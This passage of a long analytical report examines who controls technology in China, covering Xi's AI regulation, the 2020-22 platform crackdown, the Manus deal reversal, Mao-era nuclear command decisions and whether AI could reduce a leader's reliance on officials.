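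At another Politburo study session, on 28 November 2025, Xi warned that the Party could not stay in power for long unless it mastered the internet. Zhuang quotes the warning and applies it to AI. He writes that regulation once dealt mostly with information, and now extends to data, algorithms, large models and agents. Officials used to regulate mainly content, but now also regulate the behaviour of services and the people or companies behind them.

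Asking models about matters on which Xi and the Party's own texts disagree, such as life tenure, could show whose doctrine they have learned. A model faithful to the texts could explain why Deng wanted leaders to retire and might apply his argument to the present, which a model faithful to Xi would avoid doing. A ranking of overall compliance, like the one from Fudan, can't distinguish between these models, because most test questions probably concern subjects on which Xi and the Party agree.

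The rule is also open to dispute within the government. In 2024 Premier Li Qiang called for "a relaxed environment" for the AI industry, and the State Council had urged regulators and courts to be tolerant, but draft rules published that May pointed towards stricter security requirements. The Strategist describes these as mixed signals and says enforcement can be patchy. Zhuang himself complains that some platforms still care more about traffic than responsibility. Companies therefore have some room to decide how strictly to filter, but they bear the risk of guessing wrong.

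### Who can switch a system off

Shih is "all but certain" that a person or team at DeepSeek's headquarters can shut down its service. He offers no direct evidence, but infers this because every major Chinese internet company has such a team. He gives the example of a model that produces material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors can remove it. As AI spreads, he expects the Party to put people with the same power in government agencies and in companies that use AI. Ding has spoken about the need for brakes on AI.

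It is less clear who would run the wider emergency system, because the sentence in the October 2026 guidelines that calls for one names no body to run it. Elsewhere, the guidelines ask departments to supervise together. Joint supervision may work for a fake video, which officials can deal with in hours or days. It would be riskier if an AI agent were attacking computer networks, because the cyberspace office, the industry ministry, the police and the company might each wait for somebody else to give the order to act.

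China's support for open-source AI also limits the ability of anyone there to shut down Chinese models. Some of Shih's collaborators have downloaded DeepSeek's open model to their own hard drive. A team at the company's headquarters can shut down its website and app, but not those copies. When Xi encouraged open-source development in Shanghai, he was in effect accepting that Chinese officials would be unable to shut down many Chinese models abroad.

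Chinese officials can generally stop an AI system only if no one above them wants it running. A censor can take a chatbot offline over banned content, but he would have no authority to stop a system that Xi wanted to keep running. Neither would any of the bodies that handle AI, because Xi chairs two of them and his subordinates run the rest. On paper, the Central Committee could still order a shutdown, but its members owe their jobs to Xi.

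## What the 2020 to 2022 crackdown on technology platforms shows about control

China's rulers have already shown on a large scale that they can command private technology firms. Between November 2020 and mid-2022, officials stopped a record share sale, fined the largest online retailer, pulled the main ride-hailing app from app stores and barred tutoring companies from making a profit. The interviewer in Project Syndicate's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* says the crackdown cost technology firms more than $1 trillion in market value. That figure is rough, because rising American interest rates and the threat of delisting from American stock exchanges also pushed prices down.

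### Four cases

Ant Group runs Alipay, a payment app, and arranges consumer loans. Its founder, Jack Ma, also co-founded the online retailer Alibaba. Ant planned to sell $37 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, which would have been the largest listing in history. On 24 October Ma told a conference in Shanghai that China's financial regulators stifled innovation and that its banks thought like pawnshops. On 2 November four regulators published draft rules on online lending and summoned Ma to a meeting. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day.

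The draft rules would have badly hurt Ant's business by requiring online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. *How billionaire Jack Ma fell to earth*, a Reuters investigation (Zhai, Zhu and Leng, 2020), reports that only 2% of the loans Ant had arranged were on its own balance sheet. If the rule had covered all of those loans, Ant would have had to fund fifteen times as much. Regulators feared that Ant was profiting from the lending while the banks carried the risk. Ma later gave up control of Ant, and in July 2023 regulators fined it 7.12 billion yuan (about $985 million).

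On 24 December 2020, China's antitrust authority began investigating Alibaba for making merchants choose between its site and its rivals'. JD.com, a competitor, had complained about this practice in 2015. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang notes in *Agility Over Stability* (2022) that such cases could take years, but the authority finished this one in four months. It fined Alibaba almost $2.8 billion, and Alibaba thanked the regulators. Officials then summoned 34 technology firms and gave them a month to correct similar conduct, and all of them publicly promised to obey.

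Officials acted against Didi, the ride-hailing company, on data security grounds. The Cyberspace Administration had reportedly urged Didi to review its data security before selling shares abroad. Didi listed in New York anyway. Two days later, on 2 July 2021, the agency announced an investigation, and it soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. By the end of the year Didi had announced that it would leave the New York exchange. In July 2022 the agency fined it 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion).

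The tutoring ban went furthest because it ended a business model. On 24 July 2021 the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council published rules that required companies teaching school subjects to become non-profit and barred them from raising money on the stock market or taking foreign capital. Shares in the largest tutoring companies had already lost more than half their value in one day as word of the rules spread.

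The state also bought small stakes, known as "golden shares", in some companies. Short-video firms need a licence from the Cyberspace Administration, and a government investor on the board helped them get one. Zhang told The Wire China that the government's representative helps appoint an editor to oversee content and can veto some decisions, including mergers and share listings. As of 2024 the government had used golden shares mainly in social media companies, and she warned against overstating their influence.

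### Who stopped the Ant listing

A week after the suspension, the Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had made the decision himself. Unnamed Chinese officials told the newspaper that he had ordered regulators to investigate Ant and, in effect, to shut down the listing (Reuters, 2020). But the newspaper also said it was unclear whether Xi or another official had first proposed stopping the listing (Na, *Even the Supreme Leader Feels Displeased with Ma Yun*).

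According to the Reuters investigation, regulators whom Ma had insulted began compiling reports on Ant, including one on how it encouraged young and poor people to run up debt. The State Council's general office wrote a report on public reactions to the speech and sent it to Xi and other senior leaders, who asked for a thorough investigation. Regulators then received written instructions from officials including Vice-Premier Liu He, Xi's trusted economic adviser.

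So even if Xi did make the decision, he based it on a file that Ant's opponents in the bureaucracy had prepared, much like the briefing books that Shih describes. The central bank had already been drafting stricter rules for companies like Ant since 2018. People in the industry knew the details of the November lending rules weeks before they were published, and publication came only nine days after Ma's speech, so officials had probably drafted the rules before he spoke.

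However, the central bank had been unable to restrain Ma on its own. About five years earlier, according to Zhai and colleagues, Ma had bypassed the bank and lobbied the central government, and the bank dropped its plans to regulate him. Ant denied that Ma had bypassed anyone. Eswar Prasad, a former head of the International Monetary Fund's China division, told the Journal that Ant was too influential for any single agency to restrain. The regulators seem to have known for years what they wanted to do, but to have needed approval from above.

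A later Journal report suggested a more political motive. According to Euromoney's *Spinning Ant's IPO*, investigators had found that well-connected people stood to profit from the listing. One investor was Boyu Capital, whose partners include a grandson of Jiang Zemin. If this was why Xi acted, the decision looks much more personal, because few regulators would dare to move against Jiang's family on their own. But Boyu had played a key role in Ant's 2018 fundraising, and some of the investors' names were already public, so their involvement doesn't explain why officials waited until two days before the listing.

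Arthur Kroeber, who founded the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, gives a simpler explanation in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why China's manufacturing economy is dominating*. He thinks the leadership saw that Ant wanted to build something like America's financial system of 2005 and feared a crash like the one that followed. Officials then told internet companies which businesses were closed to them, including some in finance, online medicine and social media. Both Xi and the central bank could have had this fear, so Kroeber's explanation doesn't show which of them was in charge.

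### Regulators who do too little, then too much

Zhang agrees that the top leadership cancelled Ant's listing, but she is more interested in why the campaign that followed was so harsh. In her account, the leaders have great power but little time or expertise, so they leave most decisions to specialised agencies. Officials in those agencies depend on their superiors for promotion and watch closely for what the leaders want.

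Until 2020 the leaders wanted internet companies to grow. An agency that punished Alibaba might have appeared to be working against the leaders, so agencies did little and passed few complaints upwards. That would explain why the antitrust authority left JD.com's complaint for five years. The leaders learned of the problems late, when Jack Ma's speech made it impossible for regulators to keep quiet. On 11 December 2020 the Politburo made preventing "the excessive expansion of capital" a priority.

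Each agency then had reason to be severe, both to prove its loyalty and to gain powers before a rival agency took them. The antitrust authority examined old mergers, the financial regulators rewrote the lending rules, and the Cyberspace Administration turned to data leaving the country. Courts could have slowed the agencies down, just as an American judge threw out antitrust suits against Facebook in June 2021. But although Chinese firms may sue a regulator, few do.

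Zhang's account explains the spread of the campaign better than the Journal's story, because Xi's anger at one speech doesn't account for fines on companies that had nothing to do with it. Zhang also points out that regulators had legitimate grounds in each case, and rejects the common view that the crackdown was a deliberate assault on private business.

But her model is hard to refute, because it fits both inaction and excess. The crucial event is the signal from the leadership, and she says little about what prompts it or whether Xi sends it alone. She usually writes about "the top leadership" as a single actor, which leaves out the relationship between Xi and his colleagues.

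The tutoring rules are the clearest public evidence of Xi's role in the crackdown. In March 2021 he described the disorder in tutoring as a chronic disease that was hard to cure, and in May the reform commission he chairs approved the plan, two months before it was published.

| Case | Instrument | Who acted | Evidence of Xi's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2020 | Lending rules, suspended listing | Financial regulators and the Shanghai exchange | Unnamed officials said he decided |
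| Alibaba, 2020–21 | Antitrust law | Antitrust authority | The Politburo he heads had set the priority |
| Didi, 2021–22 | Data-security investigation, removal from app stores | Cyberspace Administration | He chairs the commission above it |
| Tutoring, 2021 | Ban on profit, listings and foreign capital | Central Committee and State Council offices | His commission approved the plan |

### The easing from 2022

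By early 2022 the economy was weak and technology shares had collapsed. On 16 March the financial committee under Liu He promised to make the regulation of platforms predictable and to finish the campaign soon. The same committee had cleared the way on 31 October 2020 for regulators to act against Ant. On 29 April the Politburo also promised to support platform companies. Regulators still fined Didi three months after the Politburo's promise, and Ant more than a year after it. The agencies took much longer to close their cases than the leadership took to change policy.

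Companies had lost a great deal, but Alibaba and Didi had given up only a little market share, Zhang told The Wire China. Zhang also said that investment had fallen sharply and few new competitors had appeared. Officials were very effective at stopping what companies were doing, but much less effective at creating the competition they said they wanted.

In December 2023 the video-game regulator published draft rules, apparently to have an achievement to report at year's end, and the share prices of games companies plunged. Zhang thinks agencies have since had to be extremely cautious, because investors now treat any restriction as the possible start of another crackdown.

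On 17 February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Jack Ma, Pony Ma of the internet company Tencent, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree. Xi told them that the Party's policy of supporting private business would not change and that their difficulties were temporary. He also expected them to be patriotic and obey the law. In April the legislature passed a law to promote the private economy, which promises private firms equal treatment.

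Investors gave the guest list far more attention than the law that followed. That makes sense if companies depend on Xi's goodwill, since a public invitation to Ma showed every regulator that he was acceptable again. It also fits Zhang's account, in which agencies wait for such signals. A law enforced by courts that the Party controls can't give a firm the same assurance.

### What AI companies should expect

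If Xi personally decides the important cases, an AI company is in most danger when he comes to see its founder as a rival or a threat. A good record with regulators would do little to protect it, and a new leader might treat it differently. If Zhang is right, regulators will be lenient as long as the leadership wants AI to grow, until a scandal or accident leads several agencies to crack down on the industry at once. This would probably happen under Xi's successor too, since she traces these swings to habits that predate Xi, though she thinks his centralisation may have made them worse. Her account also implies that an official who notices a dangerous AI system during the lenient period has good reason not to report it.

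The rules on generative AI at first developed as Zhang would expect. The Cyberspace Administration published a strict draft in 2023, and companies and ministries that wanted growth objected. Three months later the agency issued a much weaker final version that covered only services open to the public, so companies could build models in the laboratory or use them internally without a licence. Regulators approved 11 firms within two weeks of the rules taking effect. In April 2024 Zhang predicted that regulators were very unlikely to act aggressively against any large AI firm.

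By 2026 the state was intervening much more forcefully, though mostly over people, money and technology leaving China, which the 2023 rules did not address.

### Manus, foreign money and travel

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research on its own. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025. Meta bought the business that December for about $2 billion. According to The Decoder's *Beijing brands Meta's Manus acquisition as "conspiratorial"*, which relays a Financial Times report, the National Security Commission that Xi chairs called the purchase a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base. That judgement led several agencies to review the deal under export-control, investment and competition laws. In March 2026 the state planning agency summoned two of the founders, and the authorities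 barred them from leaving China.

In a one-sentence notice on 27 April, the planner ordered the parties to undo Meta's purchase of Manus. *Beijing Pulls a New Lever*, by Trivium, a firm that analyses Chinese policy, says the notice relied on rules for security reviews of foreign investment that the government had never publicly used before. Trivium doubted that the rules applied, since they cover deals inside China and Manus had moved abroad. Reports differ on how far it had moved. ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) says Manus laid off staff in China, while Thubron's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion Manus deal over national security concerns* says it kept engineers in Beijing and Wuhan.

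The legal doubts made little difference. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported Meta's insistence that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law". But on 11 August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of their data. The travel ban on the founders probably gave the planner leverage that the investment rules alone did not. Founders now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China", according to Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba quoted in IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*.

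The sequence closely matches Zhang's model. A body under Xi sent a signal, and several agencies then acted, each using its own law. But it is unclear whether Xi reached the verdict himself or approved one that the commission's staff had prepared. There is much the same uncertainty about Ant. The motive was also partly international. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that a person briefed on the planner's thinking told the Financial Times that the order was meant to deter similar deals and gain leverage before Xi's summit with Trump.

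Thubron notes that in April 2026 officials also reportedly told ByteDance, Moonshot AI and StepFun, three of China's leading AI developers, not to take American investment without approval.

Pressure on staff has grown in steps. In 2025 the authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. In 2026 they began to require some at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before any trip abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Officials choose people by how important they think each is to the country, regardless of rank or employer. On 15 September the government introduced national rules that allow exit bans on people judged to endanger China's security in industry or technology, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*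 (2026). Later that month Bloomberg reported that some AI and chip executives also needed approval for trips by their spouses and children, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

None of these travel reports says that Xi chose the names or even proposed the lists. Judging which engineers matter requires technical knowledge, and officials well below him very likely do it.

Zhang's April 2024 prediction has held up only in part. Regulators have mostly left companies free to build and sell models in China. But InternetUA relays a report that the Cyberspace Administration was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Claude, an American model. If it punishes either company, the lenient period will seem nearly over. Trivium warns that if regulators go too far, founders who expect to be trapped may start their companies abroad.

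### When firms obey

Companies do influence policy before the leadership has decided. Pony Ma proposed the "Internet Plus" plan that the government adopted in 2015, and AI companies helped weaken the 2023 rules. Companies also sometimes bypass or ignore an individual agency. Jack Ma bypassed the central bank, if Reuters' sources are right, and Didi ignored the Cyberspace Administration's advice eight months into the crackdown.

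However, no large company openly defied an order once it was clear that the leadership supported it. Alibaba paid its fine, Didi delisted from the New York Stock Exchange, the tutoring companies gave up their main business, and Meta returned a company it had already absorbed. An AI developer that received such an order would almost certainly comply too.

Xi's personal control is harder to establish, because every source of that support was under him. Liu He was his adviser, the Politburo met under his chairmanship, and he headed the commissions that dealt with tutoring and Manus. A case in which the premier protected a company that Xi wanted to punish would show whose orders were followed, but no such case is known. If companies obey Xi because of his posts rather than who he is, a successor's regulators would get the same obedience as soon as companies believed the successor supported them.

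## What the Mao-era nuclear and missile programmes show about control

The technology platforms built their businesses before the state restrained them, but China's leaders started the nuclear and missile programmes themselves. They did so under Mao Zedong, who had more personal authority than any leader since. If one man could decide everything about a new technology in China, Mao would be expected to have done so in these programmes.

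The standard Western history is *China Builds the Bomb* by John Lewis and Xue Litai (1988). They relied on newly released Chinese material and were surprised by how much there was, according to Publishers Weekly. Historians now also use collections of Party documents and chronologies and biographies of the main leaders, according to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. Party publishers produced many of these, so they probably flatter their subjects, above all Zhou Enlai, the premier until his death in 1976.

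### The decision of 1955 and the dispute of 1961

On 15 January 1955 Mao chaired a meeting of the Party's Secretariat at which a physicist and a geologist explained nuclear energy and China's prospects of finding uranium. The meeting decided to build a bomb. Mao's reasons went back at least to the Korean War. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), by M. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros, American specialists on China's military, recounts his observation in 1950 that China had no atomic bombs and could only let the United States strike if it used them. In 1956 Mao said that China could not do without the bomb if it did not want to be bullied.

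The Soviet Union helped at first, agreeing in October 1957 to supply missiles, technical data and a sample bomb. Moscow went back on the agreement in 1959, as Aita notes in a history of China's air force, and withdrew its experts the following summer. Lewis and Xue think Soviet help was critical at the start but that the Chinese did most of the work themselves.

In the summer of 1961, during the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, some leaders at a defence industry conference wanted to stop or slow the nuclear and missile programmes and spend the money on conventional weapons and the economy. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, the vice-premier who supervised defence science, argued for continuing. So did the foreign minister, Chen Yi, who said China should have the bomb even if the Chinese had to pawn their trousers. Mao sided with Nie, and inspectors then reported that a test in 1964 was possible.

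By 1961 the famine had damaged Mao's standing, and Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping were handling much of the daily business. Senior officials could therefore argue against a programme he had approved, and they were arguing about money, which they knew more about than he did. But both sides needed him to settle the matter.

### Zhou Enlai's commission

The bomb needed special steels, chemicals, instruments and explosives from factories under many ministries. In November 1962 the leadership created a commission, later known as the Central Special Commission, to coordinate the ministries' work. Zhou chaired it, and the other members were seven vice-premiers, including Nie, and seven ministers. Mao was not a member, but he approved the proposal with a short note telling everyone to cooperate.

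The commission did the same job as today's central commissions, but the premier, Zhou Enlai, chaired it and Mao received the results. An extract from Fravel's book *Active Defense*, published in ThePrint as *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, describes how this worked in 1964. In April the commission set up a command department under General Zhang Aiping, who reported directly to Zhou. A special telephone line connected the test site to Zhou's office.

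On 16 and 17 September the commission debated the date of the first test. One group wanted October and another the spring of 1965. Zhou took both options to Liu Shaoqi and Mao, and Mao chose October, "since it will scare people". When the weather forecast changed, Zhang, a general at the test site, suggested waiting for a clear spell between 15 and 20 October. Zhou agreed, and only then sent the report to Mao and seven other leaders, who approved it. Zhang and Zhou had effectively chosen the days within the month Mao picked.

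China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. Soon afterwards Zhou told Zhang and a vice-minister that "the centre" had decided to drop a bomb from an aircraft in 1965, test a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and test a hydrogen bomb in 1967. Engineers kept to this timetable. They tested the missile on 27 October 1966 and the hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967, 32 months after the first atomic test (Wikipedia's *People's Liberation Army Rocket Force*). Nie supervised both tests in person, as well as a smaller test of the hydrogen bomb's principle in December 1966 (Wikipedia's *Nie Rongzhen*).

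### What Mao decided and what he left to others

| Question | Who prepared the answer | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build the bomb (1955) | Scientists and Zhou | Mao, with the Secretariat |
| Whether to continue (1961) | Nie and his opponents | Mao |
| When to test (1964) | Zhou's commission | Mao for the month, Zhou and Zhang Aiping for the days |
| Whether to use the bomb first (1964) | Zhou and three drafters | Mao, with five colleagues |
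| How many weapons to build | Weapons scientists, through procurement plans | Mao, in very general terms |
| How to design the weapons and who should work on them | Scientists and the weapons ministries | The same people, with Nie and Zhou |

The pledge not to use nuclear weapons first is the best example of a personal idea that became state policy. Mao said in 1960 that China might produce a few atomic bombs as a defensive weapon but by no means intended to use them. On 11 October 1964, five days before the test, Zhou began drafting a government statement with the editor of People's Daily, a deputy foreign minister and a deputy head of the Propaganda Department. The draft went to Mao, Liu Shaoqi, Lin Biao, Deng Xiaoping, Peng Zhen and He Long on 14 October. It promised that China would never use nuclear weapons first, "at any time and under any circumstances", and would not attack countries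 that had none.

Fravel names three men who assisted Zhou. Only one was a diplomat and none was a soldier, though Zhou had also consulted officials of the General Staff. The pledge was therefore a political decision that the army had to accept. Fravel explains that a force that can only strike second has to survive the first strike, so China put most of its missiles in tunnels and silos and later added mobile launchers and submarines. Engineers chose the tunnels, but their choice followed from Mao's policy.

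His guidance on numbers was much looser. A few months after the test he told the American journalist Edgar Snow that "to have a few is just fine". Fravel and Medeiros found no evidence that Mao or Deng had any views on what a force needed to survive an attack and retaliate. Weapons scientists interpreted the leaders' remarks and turned them into plans for buying missiles and warheads, while the army's operational commanders had little say. Lewis and Xue think the choice of weapons in the 1960s and 1970s depended largely on what engineers could build.

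*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, by contrast, attributes the programme's success to steady political support, efficient organisation, and "institutional protection" from Mao by the Central Committee and the army. The protection argument fits the design work, in which Mao seldom interfered. But his known interventions in 1955, 1961 and 1964 all favoured the programme. The July 1958 guidelines that the article quotes, which told officials to concentrate people, materials and money on nuclear weapons, also needed his support. He endangered the programme mainly through his wider policies, first the Great Leap Forward and then the Cultural Revolution.

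### The Cultural Revolution in the weapons ministries

The Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched in 1966, reached the weapons programmes within months. Rival factions fought in the Seventh Ministry of Machine Building, which made missiles. The radicals of the Cultural Revolution Group attacked Nie in early 1967, after he and other senior leaders protested against the disorder. Nie still supervised the hydrogen bomb test that June, but Zhang Aiping, who had run China's first nuclear test, spent years in detention. Zhang returned in 1975 and replaced Nie as head of defence science, according to NDU Press (2015), the publisher of the American military's National Defense University.

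To protect the work, Zhou put the missile ministry under military control in 1967 and told rebels to keep away from test bases and important laboratories. In June 1968 a mob beat to death Yao Tongbin, one of the ministry's leading specialists in rocket materials. Zhou then had officials draw up a list of scientists for the army to guard, by force if necessary.

This protection came too late for Yao. Zhou could protect people only while Mao tolerated it, and Mao did so because he still wanted both the weapons and Zhou. Zhou could not stop the movement or protect Liu Shaoqi, whom Mao had removed. The commission's rules gave scientists no right to be left alone.

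The Cultural Revolution damaged the weapons programme less than other science and education, though the programme slowed after 1967. It did far more harm to research on how to use the weapons. Fravel and Medeiros report that the army's main research institute, the Academy of Military Sciences, had a staff of about 1,000 before the Cultural Revolution and an authorised staff of 300 by 1969. The Second Artillery, which operated the missiles, opened its first research office at headquarters only in 1978. Its first systematic study of nuclear operations appeared in the mid-1980s, more than twenty years after China got the bomb.

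### Lin Biao's alert of October 1969

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao Island, in the Ussuri River. The Soviet Union responded with a larger attack and later hinted at a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders grew increasingly alarmed, according to a study by CNA, an American defence research organisation. In late August the Central Committee ordered the border regions to mobilise. The surviving text of the order begins with a comment from Mao, "Act accordingly" (CCP Central Committee, 1969).

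Soviet negotiators were due in Beijing on 20 October. Mao and Lin Biao, his defence minister and official successor, feared that the negotiators' aircraft might carry nuclear weapons. At Mao's suggestion, the leaders left the capital so that one bomb could not kill them all. Mao went to Wuhan and Lin to Suzhou.

On 18 October Lin sent six instructions to General Huang Yongsheng, the chief of the General Staff, whose office turned them into four orders known together as the "No. 1 Order". Most of the instructions were to disperse tanks and aircraft, speed up the production of anti-tank weapons and watch the border. According to O'Neill's *Nixon intervention saved China from Soviet nuclear attack*, the dispersal involved 940,000 soldiers, 4,000 aircraft and 600 vessels. Another instruction, sent only to the headquarters of the Second Artillery, was to prepare for launch. CNA calls this the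 only time China has put its nuclear forces on combat alert.

Lin insisted that Mao personally approve any launch. One of Lin's aides warned that a single missile fired by mistake could start a world war, and suggested adding words to limit the order. Lin's instructions also included the DF-3, a missile not yet in service, so he was preparing China's nuclear forces for war without knowing exactly which missiles they had.

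CNA says that Lin gave the order without Mao's prior approval. CNA relies on a memoir by Lin's secretary, a Chinese article on the order's origins, and a later book by Lewis and Xue. Wang Dongxing, who ran Mao's bodyguard, recalled that Mao received Lin's report on 19 October, looked displeased and had it burned. After Lin's flight and death in 1971, the Party presented the order as a rehearsal for a coup.

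Lin's defenders point out that Mao had called for war preparations and had himself proposed the evacuation. Some say that Lin's office informed Mao as the order was going out, and that Mao let it stand. On this view, Lin was a nervous deputy doing what he thought Mao wanted. This seems more plausible than the claim that he was rehearsing a coup, since a plotter is unlikely to have reminded the missile force that only Mao could order a launch. But it doesn't show that Mao agreed to the order in advance. The Party gave its account after Lin's disgrace, when nobody could safely defend him, and men close to Lin had a strong motive to say that Mao knew.

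Regulations from 1967 put the missile force directly under the Central Military Commission, bypassing the regional commanders who controlled other troops, according to Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*. But the chain of command remained unclear, because Mao chaired the commission while Lin Biao, its senior vice-chairman, ran much of its business. An order from Lin would have looked to the missile force like an order from the commission.

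Mao clearly had sole control over launching missiles, but not over preparing to launch them. This gap matters because the other side may see the preparations and strike first. The gap came from the way Mao ruled. He left the army to a deputy and issued general warnings, so the deputy had to guess how far he could go. Requiring both men to agree before any alert would have closed the gap, but it would also have limited Mao.

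A month earlier, fearing a Soviet attack on the national holiday of 1 October, Lin had proposed emptying the Miyun reservoir near Beijing so that the Soviets couldn't blow up its dam. Zhou objected that the water would flood dozens of communities downstream, and the plan went no further. Lin needed other officials' cooperation to drain the reservoir, but he could alert the missile force just by sending a message to General Huang.

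### Which of Mao's choices outlasted him

Of the six men who received the draft pledge of October 1964, four had lost their posts within about four years. Liu and He Long died in custody in 1969, Peng Zhen disappeared from politics until after Mao's death, and Deng spent years in disgrace. Lin died in 1971. Deng nevertheless kept the pledge when he came to power, as did Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao. A 1996 text on missile strategy mentions "no first use" eighteen times, according to Fravel.

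Fravel and Medeiros give two explanations for this continuity. The first is that Mao and Deng both thought nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring nuclear attack and resisting threats, and that a few weapons able to survive a first strike would be enough. In 1978 Deng summed up the guideline as "few but capable". China had perhaps 75 warheads ten years after its first test and 151 in 1985, about half as many as Britain or France. The second explanation is that hardly anyone was in a position to propose an alternative. Secrecy kept most officials out of the discussion, the Cultural Revolution had closed the institutes, and officers did not question Mao's or Deng's military thought.

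If the second explanation is right, a leader's choice can last for decades without convincing anyone. A policy will look like a consensus if the only people allowed to study it must start from the leader's view. Deng could have changed course, so his agreement was real, but his officers' silence is much weaker evidence that they agreed.

Others doubt that Mao's ideas explain the small arsenal. China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026) rejects the belief that China had a special wisdom about nuclear weapons, and argues that material constraints consistently shaped its programme. Fravel and Medeiros partly answer this by pointing out that China had enough plutonium and enriched uranium to build a larger force. But warheads also need missiles, and China deployed its first missile able to reach Washington only in the early 1980s. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024), an American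 think tank, describes Mao's approach as reckless, associates no first use mainly with Deng's caution, and treats today's fast expansion as a third era. However, the 1964 statement shows that the no-first-use pledge began under Mao.

China's no-first-use pledge remains official policy, but its arsenal is no longer small. Fravel and Medeiros put it at about 120 warheads in 2010, while Wikipedia's *Nuclear weapons of China* gives a current estimate of 620. The two sources may count warheads slightly differently, but that cannot explain so large an increase, most of which has come under Xi. Mao's preference for a few weapons lasted until a leader with the money, factories and authority to build more wanted to do so. No first use may have lasted longer because the pledge is easy to keep in peacetime and China would lose diplomatically by withdrawing it.

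The Central Special Commission also outlived Zhou and Mao, who created it. In 1978 and 1979, scientists were still meeting its members, including Deng and Zhang Aiping, to set priorities for new weapons. The commission kept its function under a new leader, as those who think power rests with the Party would expect. But Deng and Zhang were powerful anyway, so the commission may have drawn more authority from them than it gave them.

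### How far the comparison with AI holds

Chinese leaders invite the comparison by often praising the spirit of "two bombs, one satellite", the usual name for the Mao-era nuclear, missile and space programmes. Xi's government calls its approach to concentrating the country's resources on important technologies the "new nationwide system", and at the April 2025 study session Xi told the Politburo to use it for AI. The system is called "new" because, unlike in Mao's time, it is supposed to work through markets and companies as well as ministries.

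The weapons programmes are also directly linked to later state funding for research on intelligent computers. Feigenbaum (2003), in *China's Techno-Warriors*, argues that a distinctively military approach to development took hold in China over the Communist era. In March 1986 four scientists, most of them veterans of the weapons programmes, wrote to Deng to warn that China was falling behind in high technology. Deng approved their proposal within days. The resulting "863" programme paid for civilian research in several fields, including intelligent computers.

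Outside China, people compare AI more often with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb in the Second World War. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a similar programme to develop AGI. A year later Reuters reported that people familiar with a secret Chinese project to build advanced chipmaking machines called it China's Manhattan Project. The chip project resembles Zhou's programme in that it has a definite product, depends on many suppliers and, according to Reuters, comes under a strategy that Ding Xuexiang runs. But its success would give China better chips without determining how people use them.

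AI models fit the comparison much less well, partly because companies make them. In the 1960s everyone who worked on the bomb worked for the state, which was also the only customer. Zhou could move an engineer from Shanghai to the desert without answering to investors. DeepSeek and Alibaba would very likely obey a clear order, as the platforms did, but they have investors to answer to and choose most of their own research. Mao's officials decided from the start what the scientists worked on, whereas Xi's officials mostly learn of a new model after a company has built it.

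AI also has too many uses, from writing software to grading homework and guiding drones, for one rule to cover. A nuclear weapon has so few that Mao could settle the main question with a single pledge and leave engineers to work out the rest. Leaders can still set firm limits on a few uses of AI. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That limit is clear because very few people can fire a nuclear weapon.

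Mao also had clear points at which to make decisions. The first test needed a date, and the commission offered him two. AI companies release improved models every few months, and no single release requires Xi's approval. He could create a decision point by requiring his approval for the largest training runs, but he would then depend on officials to judge which runs matter, much as Mao depended on his scientists to design the bomb.

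The comparison is strongest for computing power. Advanced chips, like plutonium, are scarce, expensive and easy to count, and data centres are hard to hide. A leader who controlled most of China's chips could decide who trains the largest models, or delegate that power to a commission, as Mao did with Zhou. Deng inherited warheads that the army could count and only one chain of command could fire. Xi's successor will inherit state data centres in much the same way, but he will not control every copy of the models, because officials cannot recall copies of open ones.

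## Could AI free a leader from depending on Party officials?

Mao could order China to build an atomic bomb, but he needed Zhou Enlai to run the programme and thousands of engineers to do the work. Xi depends on others in the same way, on a larger scale. He can sack almost anyone, as the recent purges showed, yet he complains that officials ignore or misapply some of his directives. Officials can delay an order, carry it out badly or leave facts out of a report, which gives the Party's organisation some power even over a dominant leader. It would have less of that power if AI did enough of the officials' work.

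### What a ruler needs officials for

A ruler needs officials to keep him informed, administer the country, use force on his behalf, and keep the economy producing the revenue that funds the rest. AI has progressed much further with some of these jobs than with others.

Much of the information a general secretary gets about a province comes from the people who run it, and they have good reason to leave out their own failures. Leaders therefore also look for private sources. Shih told Patel that Ding Xuexiang almost certainly won Xi's trust partly by sending him information about other leaders in Shanghai, then a stronghold of Jiang Zemin's, though this is Shih's inference.

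AI can already take over some of the reading. Shih uses DeepSeek's model for his own research and says that simple questions bring up the latest Chinese policy documents and officials' statements. Xi's staff could presumably search provincial reports the same way, without waiting for a summary. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of the literature on automation and democracy, von Knebel (2026) expects AI to let autocracies centrally process amounts of information that the Soviet Union could not handle. But this forecast is about the volume of information, and local officials would still write many of the reports.

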